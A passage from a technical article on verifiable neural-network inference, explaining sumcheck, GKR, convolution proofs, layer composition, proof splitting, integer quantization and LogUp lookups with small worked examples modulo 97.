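Counting multiplications overstates the time saved. AI chips are built for matrix products of 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but the prover multiplies large field elements. According to Xia and colleagues, provers on GPUs run almost entirely on the slower integer units. The proof also covers the product only modulo the prime and before any rounding, so the rounding needs a separate proof.

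### Where the gain shrinks

The saving depends on the shape of the matrices. Multiplying a T × k matrix by a k × d matrix takes Tkd multiplications, and mixing the rows and columns takes Tk + kd. The product therefore takes

Td / (T + d)

times as many multiplications as the proof, leaving aside the small sumcheck at the end. The inner length k cancels out. For the Qwen2.5-32B product with 4,096 tokens, the ratio is about 3,600. For the 2 × 2 example it is 1, and the final round makes the proof more expensive than the product.

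With a single token, T is 1 and the ratio falls just below 1. The product is then a matrix times a vector, which uses each weight once. To prove it, the prover has to combine all 142 million weights in field arithmetic, so only the verifier still saves work.

Language models generate text this way, one token at a time. A provider that proved each step separately would lose the advantage of sumcheck and have to prove the growing context again for every new token. Xia and colleagues note that recent systems prove a whole generated sequence at once, which puts the tokens back into one large matrix. The weights then need mixing only once per proof, however long the sequence is.

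Long sequences create a different kind of work for the prover in attention, the part of a language model that compares every token with the tokens before it. Attention multiplies two matrices that the model has just computed, producing a table of scores with one row and one column per token. Sumcheck removes the multiplications behind each score, but the prover still has to account for the scores themselves, which are intermediate values. Doubling the text length quadruples the number of scores. In Solberg's proofs for sequences of 16,384 tokens, attention makes up about half of the work.

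### Convolutions as polynomial products

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, over an image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds the products. In one dimension, the kernel (1, 2) and the input (1, 2, 3) give two outputs, 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 and 1 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 8. Real layers have many channels, such as the red, green and blue values of each pixel, and a separate kernel for every pair of input and output channels. A layer with an n × n output, m × m kernels, c input channels and d output channels takes n²m²cd multiplications.

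One way to avoid encoding all of these is to treat a convolution as a product of polynomials. For example, the input 1, 2, 3 becomes 1 + 2X + 3X², and the kernel 1, 2, taken in reverse order, becomes 2 + X. Their product is 2 + 5X + 8X² + 3X³, and the two middle coefficients are the outputs. *vCNN* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2020) proves convolutions in a constraint format designed for polynomials and uses an ordinary format for the other layers. It reports proving 20 times faster on a simple network for handwritten digits and 18,000 times faster on VGG16, a large image network.

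Liu, Xie and Zhang (2021), in *zkCNN*, used sumcheck instead and went through a Fourier transform. The transform evaluates a polynomial at the powers of a number that cycles back to 1. Modulo 97, the powers of 22 are 22, −1, −22 and 1, which gives four points. The proof then follows these steps:

1. Transform the input. At the points 1, 22, −1 and −22, the input polynomial has the values 6, 42, 2 and 51.
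2. Transform the kernel, after padding it with zeros to the same length. Its values are 3, 24, 1 and 77.
3. Multiply the two lists entry by entry, which gives 18, 38, 2 and 47.
4. Transform back. The only polynomial of degree 3 or less with these values has the coefficients 2, 5, 8 and 3.

A Fourier transform multiplies a vector by a fixed public matrix, so the prover can use a sumcheck for it too. The fast Fourier transform of N numbers takes on the order of N log N steps. Liu and colleagues found a way to prove it in time proportional to N, so for large inputs, proving the transform takes less work than computing it.

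*zkCNN* (2021) reports proving one VGG16 prediction in 88.3 seconds, with a 341 KB proof that took 59.3 milliseconds to check. It also reports a speedup of 1,264 times over earlier work. According to the video published with the paper, this figure is an estimate against vCNN. In the video's measured comparison, on a small network called LeNet-5, zkCNN is 213 times faster than another system, ZEN.

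The Fourier route requires the prover to prove a transform, a list of products and an inverse transform, whereas a matrix product needs only one sumcheck. The verifier must also either compute a value from the transform matrix or have the prover prove it, which makes the proof longer. A 3 × 3 kernel must be padded to the size of the whole image for every pair of input and output channels.

### Convolutions as matrix products

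Balbás and colleagues (2023) skip the transform and rewrite the convolution as a matrix product. With a 3 × 3 input containing the numbers 1 to 9 and a 2 × 2 kernel with rows (1, 0) and (2, 1), the kernel covers four patches of the input. Each patch becomes one row of a new matrix: (1, 2, 4, 5), (2, 3, 5, 6), (4, 5, 7, 8) and (5, 6, 8, 9). Multiplying that matrix by the kernel, written as the column (1, 0, 2, 1), gives the four outputs 14, 18, 26 and 30.

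So far this is only a matrix times a vector, the case where sumcheck saves the prover nothing. Channels change that. Every output channel has its own kernel, which adds a column on the right, so the layer becomes a true matrix product with d columns. For several input channels, the layer adds up one such product per channel. Balbás and colleagues do not prove these products separately. They let the sumcheck run over the channel number as well as the position in the kernel:

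Ỹ(r, s) = Σ<sub>x, σ</sub> X̃(r, x, σ) × W̃(x, s, σ).

Here r is the random point for the output position, s is the random point for the output channel, x runs over the kernel positions, and σ runs over the input channels. A layer with 3 × 3 kernels and 512 input channels takes 13 rounds, 4 for the kernel padded to 4 × 4 and 9 for the channels. The prover sends 41 field elements, regardless of the number of output channels.

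A proof for a batch of N images works in a similar way. The verifier picks one more random point, which mixes the images into one, and the sum has the same terms as before. The proof's length therefore doesn't depend on N, and the prover handles the weights once for the whole batch. Balbás and colleagues state that batching multiplies the proving time by log N. This seems too low for large batches, since the prover has to read all N images to mix them.

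The layer before the convolution produces the original image, but the sumcheck ends with a claim about the rearranged one, in which a pixel can appear many times. In the example, the central 5 appears in all four rows. The prover therefore runs another sumcheck, using a public table of which pixel goes where, to turn this claim into one about the original image. The paper's formulas for the convolution omit this step. Balbás and colleagues include it in the slides for their conference talk, and the proof length then does depend on the image size.

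The table compares the methods. It covers only the interactive part, and the claims left at the end still have to be settled.

| | Prover's work | Field elements sent | Verifier's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix product, n × n (Thaler) | O(n²) beyond the product | 3 log n + 2 | O(log n) |
| Convolution by Fourier transform (Liu and colleagues) | O(n²cd) | O(log²(n²cd)) | O(log²(n²cd)) |
| Convolution as a matrix product (Balbás and colleagues) | O(cm²(n² + d)) | 3(2 log m + log c) + 2 | O(log(cm²)) |
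| The same, with rearranging | O(cm²(n² + d)) | O(log(cn²)) | O(log(cn²)) |

A deep layer of an image network with 14 × 14 outputs, 3 × 3 kernels and 512 channels on each side takes about 462 million multiplications. The formula for the Fourier method gives 51 million and the one for the matrix method gives 3.3 million. Both formulas leave out constant factors, so the comparison between them is only rough.

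In theory, the matrix method has the faster prover when the number of output channels is at least m², the number of weights in a kernel. Modern networks mostly meet this condition because they use small kernels and many channels. With a single channel and a very large kernel, the rearranged matrix repeats each pixel thousands of times, and Balbás and colleagues found that zkCNN's prover was faster. They suggest choosing the method separately for each layer.

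A newer protocol may make that choice unnecessary. *VerfCNN, Optimal Complexity zkSNARK for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Qu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proves multi-channel convolutions with work proportional to the size of the layer's inputs and outputs, so repeated pixels no longer add a factor of m². Proving all of VGG-16 takes 12.6 seconds, which is 6.7 times faster than zkCNN and about 10 times as long as running the network on a CPU without a proof. Typical general-purpose systems take more than 1,000 times as long as running the network.

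## Joining the layers into one proof

The sumcheck for a matrix product or a convolution ends with a claim about the layer's input, which the client usually doesn't see. That input is the previous layer's output, so the claim can serve as the starting claim for that layer.

### Passing a claim backwards

Suppose the 2 × 2 product C = AB from the previous section is the last layer of a two-layer network. The activations A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] come from the first layer, which multiplies the client's input M = [[1, 1], [3, 1]] by the weights U = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]. (A real network would apply an activation function in between.) The client knows M and C. The sumcheck for the last layer ended with the claims that the extension of A is 11 at (3, 4) and the extension of B is 18 at (4, 5).

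The first layer's sumcheck starts from the claim about A. Mixing the rows of M with the factors −2 and 3 gives (7, 1), and mixing the columns of U with the factors −3 and 4 gives (1, 4). The sum of products is 7 + 4 = 11, as claimed. The prover sends

(7 − 6X)(1 + 3X) = 7 + 15X − 18X²,

whose values at 0 and 1 are 7 and 4. The verifier picks 6, where the polynomial is −551, or 31 modulo 97. The prover states that the extension of U at (6, 4) is 19. The verifier computes the extension of M at (3, 6) directly from the input and gets −29, or 68. Since 68 × 19 = 1,292, which is 31 modulo 97, the verifier accepts once the commitment confirms the two weight values.

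The prover never sent A or committed to it. The verifier learned only one number about A, 11, and checked it with the first layer's sumcheck.

Changing the last entry of C from 50 to 51 again leaves the prover with a false output claim of 84. The prover can send 70 + 39X + 2X², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 84, and at the challenge 4 the running claim becomes 64 instead of 4. The commitment fixes the weight value at 18, so the prover must claim that the extension of A is 79, because 79 × 18 is 64 modulo 97. The verifier can't tell that the true value is 11, but the prover must now defend 79 in the first layer, for example with 7 + 83X − 18X². At 6 this gives 51, while the verifier computes 68 × 19 and gets 31. Unless a challenge happens to make the claim true, the error passes back through the layers to the input, which the client can check.

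### GKR and SafetyNets

The GKR protocol does this for any computation that consists of layers of additions and multiplications. Each value in a layer has a binary label. Let add(z, b, c) be 1 if gate z adds the values b and c of the previous layer, and 0 otherwise, and define mult(z, b, c) the same way for multiplication gates. Then each layer's values satisfy

V<sub>out</sub>(z) = Σ<sub>b, c</sub> [add(z, b, c) × (V<sub>in</sub>(b) + V<sub>in</sub>(c)) + mult(z, b, c) × V<sub>in</sub>(b) × V<sub>in</sub>(c)].

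As with the matrix product, the equation still holds at random points if every table becomes its multilinear extension. The protocol runs as follows:

1. The prover sends the output. The verifier picks a random point and computes the output's extension there.
2. The two run a sumcheck over b and c. For an input layer of 2<sup>ℓ</sup> values, this takes 2ℓ rounds.
3. The verifier computes the extensions of add and mult at the random point, which it can do because the circuit is public. The prover states the two remaining values, of V<sub>in</sub> at two different points.
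4. The parties merge these two claims into one and repeat from step 2 for the layer before.
5. At the first layer, the verifier checks the final claim against the input.

Most entries of the wiring tables are zero, and provers can use this to keep their work proportional to the size of the layer. The verifier can evaluate the wiring with little work if it is regular enough to have a short formula. Otherwise, someone the verifier trusts has to commit to the wiring tables in advance, and the prover then proves their values. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) describes the version of the equation that current systems use, in which the weights are part of the input layer and extra terms cover gates that read from that layer directly. Without those terms, the last layer's weights would have to pass through every earlier layer.

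SafetyNets (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) was the first system to specialize this method to neural networks. It uses Thaler's sumcheck for the matrix products and a GKR-style sumcheck for the activation functions. The network has to be an arithmetic circuit, so it uses a squaring activation function instead of the common ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Its pooling layers, which shrink an image by combining neighbouring values, add the values instead of taking the largest. The client has to know the weights because it evaluates their extensions itself, so SafetyNets works for a client that outsources its own model but not for a provider that keeps its model secret.

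Even squaring needs a sumcheck. Take the values (7, 8), whose squares are (49, 64). At the point 3, the extension of the first list is 10 and that of the second is 94, while 10² is 100. The two differ because squaring the extension raises its degree. The prover instead shows that

Ỹ(r) = Σ<sub>x</sub> I(r, x) × Z̃(x)²,

where Z is the list before squaring, Y the list after it, and I the weighting factor that picks out entry x. This sum has three factors, so each round's polynomial has degree 3.

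Squaring also makes the numbers grow, and a circuit with only additions and multiplications cannot round them back down. With 8-bit inputs and weights and 1,024 inputs per neuron, a neuron's sum can take 26 bits. Its square can take 52 bits, and the next layer's sum can take 70, which is more than a 61-bit field can hold. SafetyNets had to scale its numbers to fit, and it tested only networks with three and four layers.

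### Two claims about one tensor

Many language models have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Suppose the network in the example returns D = AB + A instead of AB. The extension of a sum is the sum of the extensions, so a claim that the extension of D at (3, 5) is 178, or 81 modulo 97, splits into a claim of 69 for AB and a claim of 12 for A. The product's sumcheck then ends as usual with a claim about A at (3, 4), so the verifier has two claims about the extension of A, that it is 11 at (3, 4) and 12 at (3, 5).

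If the verifier checked each claim separately, the number of claims could double at every layer and reach a billion after 30 layers. The original GKR protocol avoids this by drawing a line through the two points. Here the line is (3, 4 + t), and the prover sends the extension of A along it, 11 + t. The verifier checks that this gives 11 at t = 0 and 12 at t = 1, then picks a random t, say 2. The single remaining claim is that the extension of A is 13 at (3, 6). If either original claim is false, any polynomial that passes the verifier's check differs from the true one, and the two agree at no more points than their degree, which is at most the number of variables.

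Balbás and colleagues merge any number of claims at once with another sumcheck. The verifier picks a random multiplier, say 2, and combines the claims into 11 + 2 × 12 = 35. Both points have row coordinate 3, so the sumcheck only needs the mixed row (7, 8). The factors are (−3, 4) for column point 4 and (−4, 5) for column point 5. They combine to (−3, 4) + 2 × (−4, 5) = (−11, 14), and −11 × 7 + 14 × 8 = 35. The prover sends the polynomial (−11 + 25X)(7 + X). At the challenge 6, this is 42 × 13, or 61 modulo 97. The verifier can compute 42 itself, which again leaves the claim that the extension of A is 13 at (3, 6). In general, the sumcheck runs over the whole tensor, and the prover's work is the number of claims times the tensor's size.

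Putting the random combination into the next layer's sumcheck avoids the extra sumcheck, but the verifier then has to evaluate more wiring values. Attention also needs merging, since it computes three different matrices from the same input.

### Why the layers can be proved separately

The arguments so far covered particular layers. Balbás and colleagues state the general rule, which depends on the definitions of a fingerprint and of a protocol for one operation.

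A fingerprint H takes data x and a random value r and returns a short value H(x, r). It is sound if, for any two different x and x*, the probability over r that H(x, r) = H(x*, r) is negligible. This is much weaker than collision resistance because the data has to be fixed before r is known, whereas nobody should be able to find two inputs with the same collision-resistant hash even with full knowledge of the function. The multilinear extension's value at a random point meets this definition. Balbás and colleagues give another example in their conference slides, a polynomial in one variable whose coefficients are the entries of x, evaluated at r. For a million entries, its chance of a collision is up to about a million divided by the field size, compared with 20 divided by the field size for the multilinear extension.

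A verifiable evaluation scheme (VE) for a function f starts from a random point r<sub>y</sub> and a value c<sub>y</sub>, which the prover claims is the fingerprint of f(x). The prover has x. The verifier needs neither x nor f(x). After they exchange messages, both hold a value c<sub>x</sub>, which should be the fingerprint of x at a random point r<sub>x</sub>, and the verifier accepts or rejects. The scheme must meet two conditions:

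- Correctness: if c<sub>y</sub> is the true fingerprint of f(x) and both parties follow the protocol, c<sub>x</sub> is the true fingerprint of x and the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: if c<sub>x</sub> is the true fingerprint of x but c<sub>y</sub> is not the true fingerprint of f(x), the verifier accepts with only negligible probability.

The soundness condition guarantees nothing when c<sub>x</sub> is false. In the dishonest run above, the last layer's protocol accepted a false output because the prover had also given a false value, 79, for that layer's input.

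The composition theorem covers two functions in sequence. Let f₁ turn x into z and f₂ turn z into y, possibly using other inputs such as weights. If each has a VE that uses the same fingerprints, running the protocol for f₂ and then the one for f₁ gives a VE for the whole computation.

To see why, suppose the verifier accepts and the final claim about x is true, but the claim about y is false. Let z = f₁(x) be the correct middle value. The protocol for f₂ runs first and leaves a claim about z. If that claim is false, the protocol for f₁ has reduced a false output claim to a true input claim, which happens with probability at most its soundness error ε₁. If the claim about z is true, the protocol for f₂ has done the same, with probability at most ε₂. The combined error is therefore at most ε₁ + ε₂.

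This argument uses only the correct middle value, which x determines. It doesn't matter what the prover computed or stored for z, so the prover doesn't need to commit to it.

Repeating the argument gives a VE for the whole network. To turn it into a proof, the verifier computes the fingerprint of the output at the start and checks the claim about the input at the end. When the weights are private, the prover commits to them before it receives any challenge. Balbás and colleagues treat all the layers' weights as one large polynomial, and all the wiring tables as another. Merging then leaves one claim about the weights, one about the wiring tables and one about the input, which the verifier checks using commitments.

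### Adding up the errors

A lie needs to survive only once, so the errors of the layers add up. For a network with 100 layers, each with a sumcheck of 40 rounds at degree 3, the total is

100 × 40 × 3 / 2<sup>124</sup> = 12,000 / 2<sup>124</sup> ≈ 2<sup>−110</sup>

in Solberg's field. Merging adds a little. According to Balbás and colleagues, merging claims about a tensor with 2<sup>ℓ</sup> entries has an error of (2ℓ + 1) divided by the field size. With ℓ = 20, one merge per layer adds 4,100 to the numerator, and the total is still about 2<sup>−110</sup>. Doubling the depth of the network costs one bit of security.

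If the challenges came from Solberg's 31-bit base field, the bound would be 12,000 divided by about 2.1 billion, or about 1 in 178,000. A provider that proved millions of answers could then expect some false ones to get through, even with a live verifier. This is why systems with small fields draw their challenges from an extension field, although multiplication there is slower.

Published bounds are not always consistent about small factors. Balbás and colleagues give the error of a GKR layer as 2ℓ divided by the field size, but their general bound, the number of rounds times the degree divided by the field size, gives 4ℓ over the field size for the layer's 2ℓ rounds. The difference is at most one bit of security. The total error is negligible either way in their 256-bit field, but each field element they send takes 32 bytes.

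### Adding a new operation

To add an operation to the framework, a designer writes the extension of its output as a sum of products of extensions of its inputs. The general sumcheck then gives a VE whose soundness error is the number of factors times the number of rounds, divided by the field size. The composition theorem combines this VE with those of the other layers, so those layers and their proofs stay the same.

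For an operation that only moves or adds values, such as cropping, rotating, padding or sum pooling, the designer defines a public table P whose entry P(x, y) says how many times input x counts towards output y. The formula is

Ỹ(r) = Σ<sub>x</sub> P̃(x, r) × X̃(x),

and several such steps in a row can share one table and one sumcheck. Rescaling every value by the same constants needs no messages at all. If Y = αX + β, the claim about X is the claim about Y minus β, divided by α. Batch normalization, a common step in image networks, has this form when the network runs, because its constants no longer change.

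Balbás and colleagues also cover recurrent networks, which feed their own results back in as they read a sequence. The prover unrolls the loop into a deeper network with one set of layers for each step, so the proof grows with the length of the sequence. They expect it to be practical only for short sequences.

Functions such as ReLU and max pooling do not fit the pattern as easily, because no low-degree polynomial computes them exactly. The prover has to commit to extra values, such as the binary digits of each number, so the commitments grow with the number of activations even though the activations themselves stay uncommitted. Balbás and colleagues left lookup arguments, now the usual solution, to future work.

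### Checking the headline gains

Their abstract claims proofs up to 5 times faster and 10 times shorter than the previous best. Both figures come from a comparison with zkCNN on a single convolution. The paper gives its results in the text and one chart, and it covers only the sumcheck part of the proof.

On one thread of a 3 GHz server processor, Balbás and colleagues proved a convolution with a 4 × 4 kernel in 1.3 milliseconds for a 32 × 32 input and 98 milliseconds for a 256 × 256 input. At this small kernel size, their proof was 5 times faster than zkCNN's. With several channels, the proving time hardly changed as the number of output channels rose from 1 to 128, as the theory predicts. They had no zkCNN times for multiple channels, so they could not compare measured times in that case.

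The proof was 0.64 KB for an 8 × 8 kernel and 1.4 KB for a 128 × 128 kernel. These sizes match the formula in the previous section, which gives 20 and 44 field elements, at 32 bytes each. zkCNN's proofs ranged from 5.6 to 8.4 KB. The paper describes the gain as eightfold, but it could be anywhere from 4 to 13 times, depending on which sizes one compares.

The benchmarks leave out the step that rearranges the input. For a small kernel on a large image, this step's sumcheck has more rounds than the convolution's, although Balbás and colleagues expect it to have fewer and so to add little. By their own formula, the sum runs over the input's pixels, which takes 16 rounds for a 256 × 256 image, compared with 6 for a convolution with an 8 × 8 kernel. These 16 rounds add about 1.6 KB, so the proof would be about 2.2 KB, at most four times shorter than zkCNN's. In a full network, the prover can often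 fold this step into a neighbouring layer.

The commitments matter more for speed. For the 256 × 256 input, the prover took 191 milliseconds to commit and 400 to prove the committed value. If the fivefold gain means zkCNN's sumcheck took about 490 milliseconds, the total falls from roughly 1,080 milliseconds to 690, a speedup of 1.6. In a deeper network, the commitments take a smaller share of the time. Sumchecks were about two thirds of zkCNN's proving time, so making them all five times faster would about double its overall speed, and eliminating them entirely would triple it.

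For image processing, Balbás and colleagues compared their convolution with ZK-IMG, a system for proving edits to photographs:

| | Balbás and colleagues | ZK-IMG |
|---|---|---|
| Proving, 128 × 128 image | 0.11 s | 2.7 s |
| Checking, 128 × 128 image | 0.117 ms | 5.3 ms |
| Proving, large image | 3.3 s (720 × 480) | 78 s (1280 × 720) |
| Proof size, large image | 0.64 KB | 11 KB |

The two large images differ in size by a factor of 2.7, so the 24-fold gain is only about 9-fold per pixel. ZK-IMG ran on faster hardware, but its times cover a complete proof system with commitments. For whole networks, the slides show only a timing chart for the eight convolutional layers of VGG11, an image network whose activation layers were not implemented. The framework's main contribution is therefore the composition theorem, and these experiments give little evidence of how fast the framework would be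 on a complete network.

### Cutting the chain

In a chained proof, each layer's sumcheck starts from the claim the previous one left, so the prover has to handle the layers in order. It can use many processor cores within a sumcheck, but the gain is limited. Sanjaya and colleagues ran zkGPT, a GKR-based prover for language models, on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. With 64 tokens, proving took 160.5 seconds on 16 threads and 147.7 seconds on 192, because the cores were waiting for memory. The prover needed 240 GB of memory for 64 tokens and 532 GB for 256.

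zkComposer cuts the network into parts and proves each part separately. For this, the activations at each cut have to be committed after all. The prover runs the model and commits to the activations at every boundary, after which the proofs no longer depend on each other. Each commitment appears in two proofs, as the output of one part and the input of the next. A binding commitment cannot open to two different sets of values, so the two parts must have used the same activations. The boundary values for 64 tokens of GPT-2 are only 64 × 768, or about 49,000 numbers, and the additional commitments took 1 to 3% of the proving time.

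The prover can then save time or memory, as these measurements for 64 tokens show:

| | Proving time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| One proof (zkGPT) | 147.7 s | 240.5 GB |
| 12 parts, proved in parallel | 30.6 s | 211.1 GB |
| Parts proved one at a time | 288.5 s | 31.9 GB |

The proof grew from 109 to 269 KB when the work was split into 12 parts. On small image networks, splitting made the prover faster but raised peak memory, because each part needs its own copy of some precomputed data. Proving VGG16 took 67.0 seconds in one part and 20.6 seconds in five, while peak memory rose from 9.6 to 17.1 GB.

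Splitting the text as well as the layers creates far more joints, because attention requires each part to receive committed values from every earlier stretch of text. For 256 tokens, splitting the text in each of GPT-2's 12 blocks into four stretches reduced the proving time from 100.4 to 88.5 seconds, but the proof grew from 336 KB to 2.1 MB and the checking time rose from 0.35 to 2.9 seconds. With eight stretches, proving was slower than with no split.

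*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) splits a language model at every layer and proves each part with a general-purpose proof system instead of sumcheck. The prover publishes a commitment to the activations at each boundary, and the proofs on both sides must open it. The verifier also hashes these commitments and each layer's position into a chain. In Wang's soundness proof, the errors again add up over the layers, but each joint now adds the probability that someone breaks the commitment or finds a hash collision. Unlike joints made by sumcheck, these joints do not hold against a prover with unlimited computing power. This matters little in practice, since the proof already relies on a commitment to the weights.

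Wang's measured parallel speedup was only 2.66 times with one worker per part, again because the cores share memory. Wang measured complete transformer blocks only up to a width of 128 numbers per token. The 68 seconds per block at GPT-2's width of 768 is a projection for a GPU.

*OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) splits the proof by operation instead of by layer. Each basic operation has its own reusable proof protocol, and the proof for a new model is assembled from these protocols. This makes the scheme nearly as modular as VEs.

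A set of valid proofs can support a false result if nothing forces each layer's input to match the previous layer's output. In the two-layer example, a prover could correctly show that the client's input M gives A, and then, in a separate proof, that some other matrix times B gives the output. If the prover starts the second proof from the identity matrix, the output is B itself. Because B is invertible modulo 97, the prover could reach any output by choosing the right starting matrix. Weights shared by two parts must also match, so zkComposer passes them along in the boundary commitment.

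The auditor also has to check every part. Wang suggests that an auditor with little time could verify only the layers that most affect the output, but a provider that changes only an unchecked layer will not be caught. The auditor must therefore choose the layers after the provider has published all its boundary commitments, and preferably at random. Checking a random half of the layers would still miss a single altered layer half the time.

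## Turning a neural network into exact integer arithmetic

The layer proofs so far use exact addition and multiplication of whole numbers. Providers normally run their models in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only the leading digits of each result. To prove a model's output, a provider first has to replace the model with an integer model, which uses exact arithmetic so that every step has one correct result.

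### Why floating point does not define one answer

Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of its additions. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each addition rounds back to 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. GPUs split long sums among many parallel units. Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues point out in *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* that programmers usually cannot control the order of the additions, so one program can give different results on the same machine. Solberg adds that results also change with the kernel (the GPU routine that computes the matrix product) and the batch shape, meaning how many requests the server processes together and how long they are.

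The differences are tiny, but a language model picks each token by comparing scores. When two tokens are nearly tied, even a tiny difference can change the choice, and the model then continues from a different text. A provider that fixes its hardware, software and batching may get repeatable results. A proof about that setup would still have to follow the order of every addition, and according to Solberg, current kernels do not fix that order.

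Floating point would also undo the savings from sumcheck. A floating-point sum of 5,120 products can involve thousands of rounding steps, and the prover would have to prove each one. Sumcheck can prove the whole sum at once only if the sum is exact, so an integer model adds all the products exactly and rounds once at the end.

### Scaling the numbers

An integer model stores a real number as a count of small steps, a format called fixed point. In steps of 1/1,024, the number 1.3 becomes 1,331. Solberg's integer Qwen2.5-32B uses this step size and 24-bit integers for the values that pass from layer to layer, so they range from −8,192 to just under 8,192. Before each matrix product, the model reduces its activations to 8 bits by dividing each row by the smallest power of two that brings every entry between −127 and 127. The weights also have 8 bits, with one power of two per column.

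Suppose a neuron has weights 0.5, 0.27 and 0.81 and inputs 1.3, −0.4 and 2.1, so the exact total is 2.243. In steps of 1/128, the weights round to 64, 35 and 104. In steps of 1/1,024, the inputs round to 1,331, −410 and 2,150. Dividing the inputs by 32 and rounding again brings them into a smaller range, as 42, −13 and 67 in steps of 1/32. The products are then all in steps of 1/4,096, so the neuron can add them as integers. The sum is 2,688 − 455 + 6,968 = 9,201, or about 2.246. Dividing it by 4 gives 2,300.25, which rounds to 2,300 in steps of 1/1,024.

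Solberg's program converts an existing 16-bit model to exact integer arithmetic in under four minutes. It first applies a fixed random rotation to the activations, which spreads unusually large values over many channels, and then picks some of the scales by running the model on 1,024 tokens of technical text. Anyone can repeat the conversion for a model with public weights. The program uses floating point, so other hardware may resolve a rare tie differently, but the proof concerns only the integers it produced.

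### Rounding as a range check

Division by 4 is exact in a field, so the field has no operation that rounds 2,300.25 to 2,300. Instead, the prover states the rounded quotient c and shows that the remainder is in the right range. For a total a and a divisor s, the condition is

0 ≤ a + s/2 − s × c < s.

With a = 9,201 and s = 4, the quotient 2,300 leaves 9,201 + 2 − 9,200 = 3, which is between 0 and 3. The quotients 2,301 and 2,299 fail because they leave −1 and 7.

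The prover then has to show that the remainder is 0, 1, 2 or 3. It could commit to the remainder's binary digits, but a 24-bit remainder has 24 digits to commit to. Solberg uses a table that lists every number below 2<sup>k</sup> next to k, for each k up to 24. One lookup in this table proves that a remainder fits in k bits, for any of these k. The lookup also ties the divisor to the model's scales, so the prover cannot pick a more convenient one.

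### Functions from tables

The same method works for functions that additions and multiplications cannot compute. The activation function in Qwen models is SiLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. Solberg's table lists the rounded value of SiLU for each of 32,769 possible inputs, and the prover shows that each input-output pair is a row of the table.

Normalization, which rescales each row of activations by its size, needs an inverse square root. The sum of squares can be as large as 2<sup>29</sup>, which is too many values to list in a table. The model writes the sum as a power of 4 times a number between 2<sup>14</sup> and 2<sup>16</sup>, so the table covers only those 49,152 numbers. For the row (42, −13, 67), the squares add to 6,422, and the model adds 1 so that the total is never zero. Multiplying 6,423 by 4 gives 25,692, for which the table holds 25,963, the rounded value of 127 ×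 2<sup>15</sup> / √25,692. The model multiplies each entry by 25,963, divides by 2<sup>15</sup> and rounds to get (33, −10, 53). The next rounding step corrects for the factor of 4.

Softmax turns a row of attention scores into positive shares that add up to 1, each proportional to the exponential of its score. The integer version takes these steps:

1. The prover states the row's largest score and proves that it is one of the scores.
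2. The model subtracts every score from the largest and looks up each difference in a table of 1,024 × e<sup>−x</sup>, rounded. Differences of 0, 1 and 2 give 1,024, 377 and 139.
3. The model adds up the results, here 1,540, and divides by the total with the help of a table of reciprocals.

The shares are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the same as the exact softmax to three decimals. The table has no negative inputs, so a prover that understates the largest score fails in step 2.

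Solberg's combined table has 2<sup>26</sup> rows, about 67 million, each tagged with the function it belongs to. Rounding even one entry differently would define a different model. He therefore uses 60-digit arithmetic to recompute every entry of the exponential and SiLU tables that lies close to a rounding boundary, and the statement includes a hash that covers the tables.

### LogUp on a three-entry table

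To prove billions of lookups at once, Solberg uses LogUp, a lookup argument that Ulrich Haböck published in 2022. It turns the question of whether every pair is in the table into an equation between two sums of fractions. Take the ReLU function on the inputs −1, 0 and 1. The table has the rows (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The model applies the function four times, with the results (1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 0). Modulo 97, the argument goes as follows:

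1. The prover commits to the four pairs and to the number of times each table row occurs, which is 1, 1 and 2.
2. The verifier picks a random multiplier, here 10, and both parties turn each pair into the single number input + 10 × output. The table becomes −1, 0, 11, and the list becomes 11, 0, 11, −1.
3. The verifier picks a random number Z, here 20, and the prover shows that

1/(Z − 11) + 1/Z + 1/(Z − 11) + 1/(Z + 1) = 1/(Z + 1) + 1/Z + 2/(Z − 11).

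The left side has one fraction per lookup, and the right side has one per table row, whose numerator is the count. At Z = 20, both sides equal 82 modulo 97.

Suppose the prover claims that the third result is (1, 0). This pair becomes 1, which is not in the table, so the left side contains 1/(Z − 1). No choice of counts on the right can cancel that fraction for every Z. Since the prover has already committed to the pairs and the counts, the two sides agree for at most three of the 97 values of Z. In this example, the left side becomes 74 and the right side stays at 82. The random multiplier matters too, because with a multiplier of 0, the false pair (1, 0) and the true pair (1, 1) would both become 1.

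The verifier cannot add up billions of fractions itself. In 2023, Shahar Papini and Haböck had the prover prove the sums with GKR, so it does not have to commit to anything that depends on Z. Two fractions add without any division:

n₀/q₀ + n₁/q₁ = (n₀q₁ + n₁q₀) / (q₀q₁).

Repeating this step builds a tree, here with 0/1 as padding on the table side:

| | Looked-up pairs | Table rows |
|---|---|---|
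| Leaves | 1/9, 1/20, 1/9, 1/21 | 1/21, 1/20, 2/9, 0/1 |
| Middle | 29/83, 30/92 | 41/32, 2/9 |
| Root | 17/70 | 45/94 |

The prover sends the two roots, 17/70 and 45/94. The verifier cross-multiplies and finds that 17 × 94 and 45 × 70 are both 46 modulo 97, so the roots are equal. It then checks each tree from the root to the leaves. For the tree of looked-up pairs, the prover sends the middle layer, and the verifier confirms that 29/83 and 30/92 add up to 17/70 modulo 97. The verifier then picks the random point 3, where the numerators' extension is 32 and the denominators' is 110, which is 13 modulo 97. It uses a random multiplier of 2 to merge these into one claim, 32 + 2 × 13 = 58.

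A sumcheck over the two pairs of leaves now proves the 58. All the leaves have numerator 1. The left denominators are 9 and 9, so their polynomial is the constant 9, and the right ones, 20 and 21, give 20 + X. With the weighting factor −2 + 5X for the point 3, the prover sends

(−2 + 5X) × [(20 + X) + 9 + 2 × 9 × (20 + X)] = −2 − 33X − 2X² (mod 97).

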